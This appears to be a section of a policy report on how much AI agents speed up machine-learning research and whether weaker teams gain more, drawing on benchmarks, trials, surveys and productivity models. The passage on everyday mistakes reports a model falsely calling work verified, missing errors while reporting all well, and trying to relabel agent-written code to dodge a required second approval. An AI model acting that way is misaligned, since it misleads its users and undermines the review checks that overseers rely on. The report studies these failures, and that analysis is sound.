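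AI agents have become much better at machine-learning research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists experiments in which agents beat human experts at speeding up the training of a small language model and at using a weaker model to train a stronger one. Agents also reproduce published research far better than they did two years ago. In July, OpenAI announced that its GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, though Kirgis and colleagues point out that the company left this out of the model's 81-page system card.

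In one of Anthropic's scored tasks, for example, the agent gets a program that trains a small language model and has to make the training finish sooner. It works on a virtual machine with a fixed type of processor, so the task uses a tiny amount of compute compared with a real training run. Only versions that pass every correctness test count. The score is the original training time divided by the fastest time the agent reaches, averaged over about 30 attempts. Anthropic equates a fourfold speed-up with four to eight hours of a person's work.

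Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, managed slightly less than that. In June 2026 Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 that Anthropic offers to vetted partners with fewer safeguards, averaged a 70-fold speed-up. Progress in between was uneven. Opus 4.8 reached a 33-fold speed-up, down from 51-fold for its predecessor, because it usually treated the result as good enough after one round of follow-up changes and stopped. The measurements are also less precise than they appear. Earlier scores depended on which type of processor each run used, and when Anthropic repeated the test on a single type, one model's score rose by 59 per cent.

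Anthropic reported four other tasks alongside this one:

| Task | Mythos 5 | Anthropic's human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up a kernel, a small program for one core calculation | 431 times faster | 300 times faster: 40 hours |
| Forecast a time series (lower error is better) | 4.51 | Below 5.3: 40 hours |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 70 times faster | Over 4 times faster: 4–8 hours |
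| Train a simulated four-legged robot | 29.5 points | Over 12 points: 4 hours |
| Write a compiler for a new programming language | 85% of complex tests passed | 90%: 40 hours |

A frontier company could not use Mythos 5 to train its next model 70 times faster. A program that one person can make four times faster in a day is badly tuned, and a frontier company's engineers have presumably already fixed most such inefficiencies in their own code.

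Anthropic used to run these tasks to rule out danger, since a model that failed them was unlikely to speed up research much. Mythos 5 beat the top human threshold on all but one, so the company stopped relying on them, and in September it did not run them for the next version, Mythos 5.1. It now uses a test called CoBench, built from problems its own engineers have solved. The model gets the company's code, logs and internal messages as they stood on some past date and must work out what was going wrong. A grading model compares the diagnosis with the cause the engineers found. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85 per cent, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that.

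### Two questions without a score

A researcher also has to choose what to try and notice when it has failed, and no program can grade those skills. Some developers have tried to test them by submitting AI-written papers to conferences. In 2025, one of three papers from a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold for a workshop. But conference reviewing is inconsistent. When NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes.

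Kirgis and colleagues instead used the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so that an agent could not look up the answers. They gave each question to an agent running on Opus 4.8, with $3,000 to spend on the model, credits for renting GPUs, a virtual machine, and access to the open web. The agent had five days, which the team later extended to six. The human researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, framed them without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets. They then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

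One question was how to design a detector for a model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. The detector should warn when new data no longer resembles the data the model is suited to. The agent considered six approaches and dismissed them all within the first fourteen hours, after small tests on artificially altered data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion a "huge leap" from a few failed attempts and gave the paper 1 out of 6, a strong reject.

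The other question was how well a developer can control a language model's personas, the characters it can take on. The agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on the first method it tried after five hours, when it gave some basic positive results. It never tested the other two methods it had planned. A later comparison with a rival method overturned the paper's main claim. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute found the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand" and gave the paper a score of 2.

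Africa and Nguyen objected mainly to the choice of data and experiments and to conclusions that did not follow from them. They also found the writing nearly impenetrable. Before they finished, the agents had already received much of this criticism from AI reviewers to which they could send drafts. Their own reviewing program never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They gave fatal flaws about as much weight as quibbles, and neither abandoned its approach and started again, though both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

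The agents did much better at engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and repaired four rented machines that kept crashing. They met only one error they could not fix, a bug in the software that connected them to the model, and the team patched it. Nine of eleven collaborators on the study had predicted that the agents would get stuck on such errors. Africa and Nguyen thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own early ones. Flagged requests to Fable 5 are routed to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic's restriction on frontier research still leaves users with an agent that can do this much.

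Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. A friendlier reviewer might have given the papers higher scores but probably wouldn't have accepted them, since both exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone is grounds for rejection.

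A more serious doubt is that the failure may be specific to Opus 4.8, which also stopped early in Anthropic's training test, rather than typical of agents in general. The team therefore repeated the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. The agent found data that had shifted in the real world, which was better than the artificial changes. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had little left to test its best candidate at scale. It made no new contribution either. Kirgis and colleagues could not properly test Anthropic's strongest model because of the limits on Fable 5, and both companies have since released better models.

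### Mistakes in everyday work

Mythos 5 also made mistakes in ordinary engineering. Anthropic used Claude to search 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version by its staff, looking for clear faults and for mistakes that a competent employee would not make. In 41 of them, the model stated an unchecked guess as fact. In 16 it reported work as done or verified when it was not, and in nine it worked around a block instead of stopping. In smaller numbers of cases, it ignored instructions or invented details.

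In one case, an employee asked the model to monitor a software release for problems. The model checked for only one type of error and reported that all was well, while tens of thousands of errors accumulated under other names. In another, it rebuilt a revenue report and described the work as "verified end-to-end" without running it, and the report failed as soon as the user tried it. In a third, an employee wanted help merging code that needed two approvals because an agent had written it. The model tried to relabel the code as the employee's own so that it would need only one approval, but a permission check stopped it.

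The groups that Anthropic described cover at most 73 of the 886 uses, though a search by the company's own model may have missed some. Typical sessions went well. In one, a researcher who studies the inner workings of models chose to investigate how to steer a model in a new direction. Claude read the existing code, built the tools, ran the experiment and reported graded results.

Most of these mistakes do little harm if the person in charge can spot them. During the failed release, the employee caught three false claims just by remarking that something did not make sense. Someone with less experience might have believed them.

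### METR's outside tests

Before Mythos 5 came out, METR ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, some from research and development. The model solved some that no public model had solved, though it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. METR told Anthropic that the tasks were not hard enough to establish the limit of the model's abilities. Based on the results, trends and information from Anthropic, METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not "fully and reliably automate" frontier projects lasting several weeks.

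METR's test of Mythos 5.1, whose results Anthropic published in September, showed a sharper difference between the two kinds of work. One task was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better on it than Fable 5 or Opus 5, although METR thought Anthropic might have trained these models on similar tasks. The model performed below expert level on another task, Sunlight, which required open-ended research and a written report, and at judging conceptual arguments. METR told Anthropic that models are strongest where a clear measure of success gives them plenty of feedback, and that feedback in much real AI research is scarcer and more expensive to get.

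Newer models do not clearly break this pattern. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that before release the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A formalised proof is written so that software can check each step, which makes feedback plentiful. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a biology exercise in which the same model showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", for example by overrating how new a small variation was. Biology is a different field, but the weakness resembles the one Africa and Nguyen found.

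### Execution, judgement and the two recipients

Anthropic reported in June that AI was speeding up its own work mostly "in engineering execution rather than research judgment". In terms of Epoch AI's six phases, agents can now do most of the building and running. They can also design experiments and analyse results when they have a numerical measure of success. They are much weaker at deciding which idea should get the chips, and at recognising when an experiment was too small to support a conclusion.

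How easily an agent can get feedback probably explains this better than any division between engineering and ideas. An agent in a speed contest needs ideas too, but it can quickly find out whether each one works. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development is open questions and how much is improving a known metric. If most of it is improving metrics, agents could speed it up a great deal even if they never write a good paper.

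This makes it hard to apply MacAskill's proposed line, which is AI that can "meaningfully" automate machine-learning research. Anthropic sets a high threshold, which a model crosses by replacing all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost or by dramatically accelerating progress. Anthropic decided that neither Mythos 5.1 nor Mythos 5.2 had crossed it. Mowshowitz disputes the decision on Mythos 5.2, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside the company about 1.9 times. A provider worried about a recipient would need a lower threshold, since METR expected even Mythos 5.1 to speed researchers up noticeably and to automate limited parts of their work.

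The near-frontier rival is well placed to use that help. Its researchers can choose the questions and overrule an agent that gives up on a good idea after one small test. Agents are best at problems with a clear target, such as matching a benchmark score, reproducing a published method, or getting the same model from less compute. The rival has many such problems because it is following a leader whose products and published results it can see.

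A state with a small AI sector could use the same agents to reproduce published work, adapt existing models to its own languages, and keep its university cluster running. But it has fewer people who would notice if an agent declared an untested system finished or spent a week on the wrong experiment. To run a frontier programme, it would still have to hire people who know what is worth building and obtain the chips they need.

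## How much faster people work with AI agents

An agent that can do a task may still save its user little time, because the user has to describe the task, wait for the result, check it and often repair it. Researchers have tried to measure the net gain among ordinary software developers and inside the companies that build frontier models. Their figures range from a 19 per cent slowdown to an eightfold increase, and much of the difference comes from what each study counted.

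### Trials with and without AI

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

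Those tools are long out of date. In August 2025, METR started another trial with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. This time AI cut the estimated time per task by 18 per cent for the returning developers and 4 per cent for the new ones, but neither figure is clearly different from zero. METR (2026) warned in February that the data were an unreliable guide to AI's current effect.

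METR had trouble running the study because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One held back tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI.

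The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI would have helped most, and METR thinks its figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers also ran several agents at once and did unrelated work while they waited, so they struggled to say how long each task took.

### Speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much more value they were producing, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

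Gains in speed and value can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. Suppose an agent helps a researcher build an interactive chart in an hour that would have taken two working days by hand, a 16-fold gain in speed. Without the agent she would not have built the chart, and it hardly improves her project. Researcher uplift is a gain in value, so the lower figures are the relevant ones.

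Even these figures may be too high. The median respondent thought that AI had already multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025. METR's trial, which was running at that time with different people, measured a slowdown. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two of the value questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

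### Counting what gets finished

Records of developers' output do not rely on memory, but the measured increase depends on which output one counts. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined records of AI use with the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. With the latest autonomous agents added to earlier tools, developers made 180 per cent more commits, which are saved sets of changes, but started or worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published 30 per cent more releases. Four app marketplaces had moderately more new apps, but total app use did not increase.

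Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to human bottlenecks. Agents can write the code for a new feature, but people may still have to decide whether users need it and whether it is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other, with zero meaning not at all. At 0.25, AI is a poor substitute for human effort, so additional AI work adds little unless people can also do more of their part.

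*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that paid for AI coding tools without spending limits. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before it is merged. By April 2026, the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

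AI may not have caused all of that. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and adjusted for anything that affected the whole company in a given month. Their main estimate is that AI increased pull requests by 46 per cent. They cite a similar result from 16,223 Microsoft engineers, who produced about 40 per cent more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most.

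Two stricter methods produced estimated gains of only about 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant. He and his colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with practice. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and roughly doubled only after nine months. Because developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, the exact size of the effect remains uncertain.

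The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and features and bug fixes increased faster than routine upkeep. This suggests that the gain didn't come from people splitting their work into smaller pieces, which a public target also tempts them to do. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Some of the extra work fell on reviewers, who each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but this measure misses outages and code that is hard to maintain. In AI research, a missed bug can be worse than an outage because it may produce a false result that other people build on.

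### Figures from frontier companies

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic called this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Some of the new code does work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes for one class of errors. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years.

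In March, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, the company's best model at the time, as they would have without AI. The question covered projects they would have worked on even without AI, which should exclude some low-value extra work. METR nevertheless suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys count tasks they took on only because AI had made them easy. Anthropic also expected the true gain to be somewhat less than fourfold.

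By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the 3.1 figure as more than three days of research output. But the figure counts agents' running time, including that of agents launched by other agents, so hours spent testing a hopeless idea count as much as hours spent finding a serious bug.

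Over the previous six months, people also had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025, but its compute had also grown a great deal. OpenAI expected its overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures of activity.

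Epoch AI studied OpenAI's engineering using the public code for Codex. It had three AI models estimate how long each merged change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, then added up the estimates for each of 41 core contributors by day. In the second quarter of 2026, the total exceeded 24 hours on 8 per cent of the contributors' working days, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. On about three days in four, however, it was under 12 hours.

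Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built things differently. The contributors may also have done work that never reached the public code, so days with little public activity could still have been productive.

### From lines of code to researcher uplift

Thomas Kwa, of METR, tried to work out how much Anthropic's eightfold increase in code would raise a researcher's total output. Let C be the amount of code a researcher produces and R be everything else, such as ideas, analysis and writing. Let b be the share of working time that went into coding before AI. A standard economic model, called Cobb–Douglas, combines the two into total output Y:

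Y = Cᵇ × R¹⁻ᵇ

Now suppose that AI multiplies the amount of code by M and does nothing for the rest of the job. C becomes M × C, and R stays the same. Dividing the new output by the old cancels everything except the factor Mᵇ:

researcher uplift = Mᵇ

Kwa sets b at 0.5, roughly the median of the values people said were reasonable. With M at 8, uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.83. This is far below 8 because half of the job has not become any faster.

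The Cobb–Douglas model assumes that the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is one. Kwa also tried values from 0.5 to 2, and uplift stayed between 2.75 and 2.91. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers who can code faster spend less time coding. They would then produce eight times as much code only if agents had made coding enormously faster, which would free many hours for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time on it, and a smaller gain in coding speed explains the same amount of code. The two effects nearly cancel when M is close to eight.

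At an elasticity of zero, an eightfold increase would be impossible, because each piece of code would need a fixed amount of other work. Even if coding took no time, researchers could at most double the other half of their job by spending the whole day on it, so useful code could at most double too.

Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which is not quite the comparison in Kwa's model. If their estimate is used in the model anyway, agents would have to make coding about 270 times faster to explain Anthropic's figure. That is hard to believe. Another possible explanation is that much of the new code was worth less than the old.

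The eightfold figure may be too high partly because AI code is wordy. Kwa estimates, with wide uncertainty, that developers who could use AI in METR's first trial wrote 1.83 times as many lines for their tasks. Dividing eight by 1.83 gives an M of about 4.4 for real code, and uplift, the square root of M, is then 2.09. If AI code were twice as long as it needed to be, M would be 4 and uplift would be 2. Kwa also considers a version in which AI speeds up important code less than trivial code, which gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08 after the same correction for wordiness.

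Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than a factor of two. Code per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times its old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then to eight times, without the models becoming much wordier. The estimate could fall further if some of the code is barely useful. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR use agents to redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. But the formula also leaves out AI's help with work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times as productive, uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

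Kwa considers about 2.5 a reasonable central estimate. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. Kwa's result depends on researchers dividing their time sensibly, but some may write more code simply because it has become more fun.

### Why a company's overall pace rises less

Anthropic's finding that AI has not produced a sustained doubling of the company's overall pace is consistent with Kwa, because an AI company's progress depends on compute as well as on its researchers. Kwa uses a rough rule proposed by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, which raises the gain in labour to the power 0.55 and the gain in compute to the power 0.45, and multiplies the results. With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 speeds up the whole organisation's research by a factor of 1.77, and doubling its pace would require an uplift of about 3.5.

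The table applies these two formulas to Anthropic's eightfold increase in code under different assumptions. Kwa chose a coding share of one half, and the rows for 30 and 70 per cent show how the results change with a lower or higher share.

| Assumption | Researcher uplift | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of working time was coding | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| The same, but AI code is 1.83 times as long | 2.09 | 1.50 |
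| 30 per cent of working time was coding | 1.87 | 1.41 |
| 70 per cent of working time was coding | 4.29 | 2.23 |
| Half was coding, and other work also improves 1.3 times | 3.22 | 1.90 |

The company's progress more than doubles only with a coding share of 70 per cent. METR's later estimate of a speed-up of about 1.9 for research inside Anthropic falls in the same range. A company can therefore get much more from each researcher and still truthfully deny that its progress has doubled. That denial offers little reassurance, since a speed-up of 1.77 would mean that a year's progress equals just over 21 months at the old pace.

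Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). AI was writing most of the company's production code, but people still steered or contributed to about 88 per cent of code changes, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend. Google DeepMind credited the higher score to more compute and organisational investment.

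Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more credit a month later. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) quotes an interview published on 29 November, in which he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Here the term means AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

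The two statements can both be true. If each improvement takes more work than the last, agents might be a major reason progress has kept to its old trend instead of slowing. The laboratory could also be releasing models more often without each one being a bigger advance. And Kavukcuoglu may have had newer results in mind.

The October finding is better evidence about pace because it rests on a measured trend, but such trends reveal changes late. As METR (2026) pointed out in July, a gain in capability is visible only once a model has it, and one must then separate AI's contribution to the gain from the contributions of human researchers and training compute. If agents had begun to speed up Google DeepMind's research over the summer, the models it had finished by October might have shown little of the effect.

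### Applying the figures to a recipient

None of these studies measured a recipient of frontier access. The companies' own researchers can use models before release, and they have colleagues who can adapt the tools to their work. A recipient would get the released version, possibly with Anthropic's restrictions on frontier research. Its engineers would also need time to learn the tools. If they improved at the same rate as the engineers in the study by He and colleagues, they would get most of the benefit only after months of use, so a short period of access would help less than the later figures suggest.

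The age of the recipient's code might matter too. At that software company, AI raised output by 44 per cent in repositories started since 2022 but by only about 12 per cent in older ones, an increase too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A new AI project, which would have little old code, might therefore benefit more than a ministry or hospital adapting decades-old systems, although the provider worries least about how the ministry or hospital would use the model.

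Heavy use of agents is also expensive. OpenAI's median researcher by usage was using more than $600 worth of model time a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. A recipient with 500 researchers would pay $75 million a year if each used $600 worth a day for 250 working days. A near-frontier rival could probably afford that, but a state with a small AI sector might have to limit the agents to a few teams. By April 2026, the average developer in He and colleagues' study cost the company $856 a month in Claude Code use, which is less than two days' use at the OpenAI median.

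A larger problem is that most of these figures compare people with AI to people without it, so they do not measure the marginal uplift over open-weight models. The exponents in Greenblatt's rule may also differ for a recipient that is short of chips, and an individual's gain may depend on skill.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that existing data, mostly scores on capability tests, may not reflect how far AI has automated research in practice. They propose further measures. A provider could make reporting these measures a condition of access and ask for records from before access began, for comparison. A recipient planning to break its promise would have an incentive to report activity, such as lines of code, but not disclose better training methods.

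The provider's pace of 1.8 in the invented example at the start is close to Kwa's result of 1.77. These studies have no counterpart to the recipient's two figures, 1.5 with a hosted frontier model and 1.2 with open-weight ones. A provider would need to know the difference between those two figures before deciding how much to withhold.

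## Whether weaker teams gain more than strong ones

Sharing a model favours a lagging recipient if AI helps weaker researchers most. If it helps stronger ones most, a recipient with full access could still fall further behind a provider that uses the same model. There seems to be no study that compares stronger and weaker machine-learning researchers, so the evidence has to come from economists' studies of customer support workers, programmers and small business owners.

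### Evidence that AI narrows differences in skill

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer support workers at a large business software company. The company gave some workers an AI assistant earlier than others, which made it possible to compare them. The assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, read each customer chat and suggested replies the worker could use, edit or ignore.

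Workers with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. The less skilled resolved about 30 per cent more. The most skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly. With the assistant, someone two months into the job did as well as someone with more than six months' experience and no assistant.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues favour the explanation that the assistant spread the habits of the best workers. Less skilled workers began to write more like their most skilled colleagues, who had little to gain from advice that resembled what they already did. The assistant helped most with moderately rare problems, which a worker had seldom met but which appeared often enough in the training data. When the data contained too little on a topic, the assistant might suggest nothing.

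Programmers show a similar but weaker pattern. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined randomised experiments on 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The experiments tested GitHub Copilot in 2022 and 2023, when it only suggested the next piece of code. Developers who used it completed 26 per cent more pull requests.

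At Microsoft, developers with shorter service increased their output by 27 to 39 per cent, depending on the measure, and those with longer service by 8 to 13 per cent. The estimates are too noisy to rule out equal gains. Length of service is also an imperfect guide to skill, since an experienced programmer hired last year counts as a newcomer.

Demirer and colleagues analysed GitHub records that cover the newer coding agents. Agents that work alongside the developer raised commits by 217 per cent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 per cent among the most active. But the least active started from an average of 0.4 commits a week and the most active from 20.7, so the increases work out to less than one extra commit a week for the first group and about 13 for the second. Activity is also not the same as skill, because an expert who rarely publishes code would fall into the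 least active quarter.

The same arithmetic applies to laboratories. Suppose that without AI a provider makes one unit of progress a month and a weaker laboratory makes 0.4. AI raises the provider's pace by 50 per cent, to 1.5, and the laboratory's by 100 per cent, to 0.8. The laboratory now falls another 5.6 months behind each year, down from 7.2. But the research gap between them grows faster than before, by 8.4 units a year instead of 7.2, because the provider does more each month. To start catching up, the laboratory would need AI to raise its pace by more than 275 per cent.

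### Evidence that AI widens them

In Kenya, AI advice may have helped owners of strong businesses and probably hurt owners of weak ones. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports an experiment with 640 entrepreneurs. Half could ask a GPT-4 assistant for business advice over WhatsApp, and the other half received standard training guides. The assistant had no clear average effect on revenue and profit. It probably made owners whose businesses had been doing badly do nearly 10 per cent worse, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15 per cent.

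The two groups asked similar questions and got similar answers, but they acted on different parts of the advice. According to HBS AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn’t Who Uses It Most*, the weaker owners tended to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or paying for advertising, which can cost money without solving the problem. The stronger owners more often chose suggestions that suited their own business. One worked out how to keep the power on during blackouts, and another added gaming accessories to a cybercafe.

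In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Cui and colleagues. They trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and applied it to public code written up to the end of 2024. When a senior developer in the United States went from no AI to the average level of use, commits rose by about 6 per cent. Early-career developers used AI more but showed no significant gain. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that senior developers are quicker to understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes.

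Their study was observational, and errors in detecting AI code probably made all its estimates too small. Cui and colleagues assigned access at random, which gives better evidence of causation, but they studied employees of large companies rather than contributors to public projects. The two studies also used different measures. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed research on AI coding assistants and counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes. A single study typically used about five of them, so two studies that disagree about juniors may not have measured the same thing.

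### Experience and coding agents

Unlike an autocomplete tool such as the early Copilot, a coding agent needs someone to describe a whole task and judge the result, which seems to shift the advantage towards experienced people. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied the agent in the programming tool Cursor. According to Plushcap's *The productivity impact of coding agents*, the study found that developers accepted agent-written code about 6 per cent more often for each standard deviation of extra experience. The newsletter article *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* explains that with autocomplete, less experienced workers were more likely to accept suggestions. Experienced developers were also more likely to ask the agent for a plan before any code. Accepted code can still be wrong, so this is only indirect evidence that experienced developers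 gain more.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude used each transcript to rate the user's expertise in the task at hand, so a senior engineer writing in an unfamiliar language could count as a novice. It also judged whether each session had succeeded and looked for hard evidence of success, such as passing tests.

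| | Novice | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| Troubled sessions that failed with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

These adjusted figures compare sessions on similar work of similar estimated value. They don't show who gained most from the agent, because there is no record of how the same people would have done without it. A novice who had no chance of succeeding alone gains a lot from a 15 per cent success rate. The ratings of expertise and success may also partly measure the same behaviour, since a user who asks the agent to run specific tests looks more expert and leaves more proof of success.

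Most of the difference is between novices and intermediate users. Intermediates did almost as well as experts, which suggests that a team needs a working grasp of its problem more than it needs top experts. Formal training in programming mattered less. In sessions that produced code, software professionals reached verified success 34 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for people from other occupations.

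At the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI increased pull requests by 27 per cent in the most junior tier, 42 per cent among senior engineers and 39 per cent among staff engineers, who rank above them. The differences between tiers were not statistically significant. Taken with the Cursor and Claude Code results, this gives little reason to expect coding agents to equalise skill, but it doesn't establish that they widen skill differences either.

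### Supplying answers and judging them

The support workers and the Kenyan owners both got advice from a model, but on different kinds of problems. A support worker's problem usually had a known solution, so a novice could send a good reply that they couldn't have written themselves. The owners faced an open question with many sensible-sounding answers, and the benefit depended on which they chose. AI research involves both kinds of work. A novice who doesn't know how to split a training run over several machines can get that knowledge from an agent, but someone still has to decide whether the run is worth doing and notice when a healthy-looking result comes from a bug.

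In a typical Claude Code session, the user makes about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. The agent therefore replaces much of the execution skill that novices lack, but leaves most of the planning to them. If later agents also took over the planning and did it well, the user's own skill would matter less and the gap could narrow again.

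AI can also narrow the gap between weak and strong performers by hindering the strong ones. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, found that an AI assistant improved conversations with customers but did not resolve more of their problems, and that it disrupted the work of top performers. Narrowing the gap this way would not improve a recipient's own research, and a provider's best researchers could avoid the disruption by not using the tool.

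Whether novices learn from the model affects what a recipient keeps when access ends. Support workers who had used the assistant were still more productive during outages, when it gave no suggestions, than before they had it. Coding agents may teach less. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues had 54 students build a website, some with an agent that edited their code and others with a chatbot that left the editing to them. The agent helped with the first task, but its users understood their code less well and were poorly prepared to extend it without help. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, describes a similar result from a trial by Anthropic in January, in which junior engineers with AI finished slightly faster but scored markedly lower on a comprehension test.

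The difference may come from how people used the tools. A support worker had to decide what to do with each suggestion while the customer waited. A student could accept an agent's edits automatically, and Balepur and colleagues found that this habit was associated with poorer understanding. A government that wanted its engineers to gain lasting skills from a period of access would have to make them read and explain the code, which would slow their work somewhat.

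### From individuals to laboratories

Nearly all these employee studies took place inside functioning firms. A junior developer at Microsoft already had a sensible assignment, a working code base and a senior colleague to review each pull request. The junior's extra output is useful partly because the senior colleague reviews it, but the junior's figures don't include the time that review takes. A laboratory staffed mostly by novices would get the extra code without the senior colleagues to review it.

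The effect of a tool may depend on the firm using it. In the experiments by Cui and colleagues, the same tool raised completed pull requests by an estimated 27 per cent at Microsoft, 18 per cent at Accenture and 54 per cent at the third company. Only Microsoft's figure was clearly different from zero. At Accenture, the share of code builds that succeeded fell by about 17 per cent. Three firms are too few to explain the variation, and the experiments were run differently, but a recipient can't assume that it will get the same average result as another organisation.

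Machine-learning teams have the same need for reviewers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI research code from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-written changes. This gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it. The analysis doesn't compare strong teams with weak ones.

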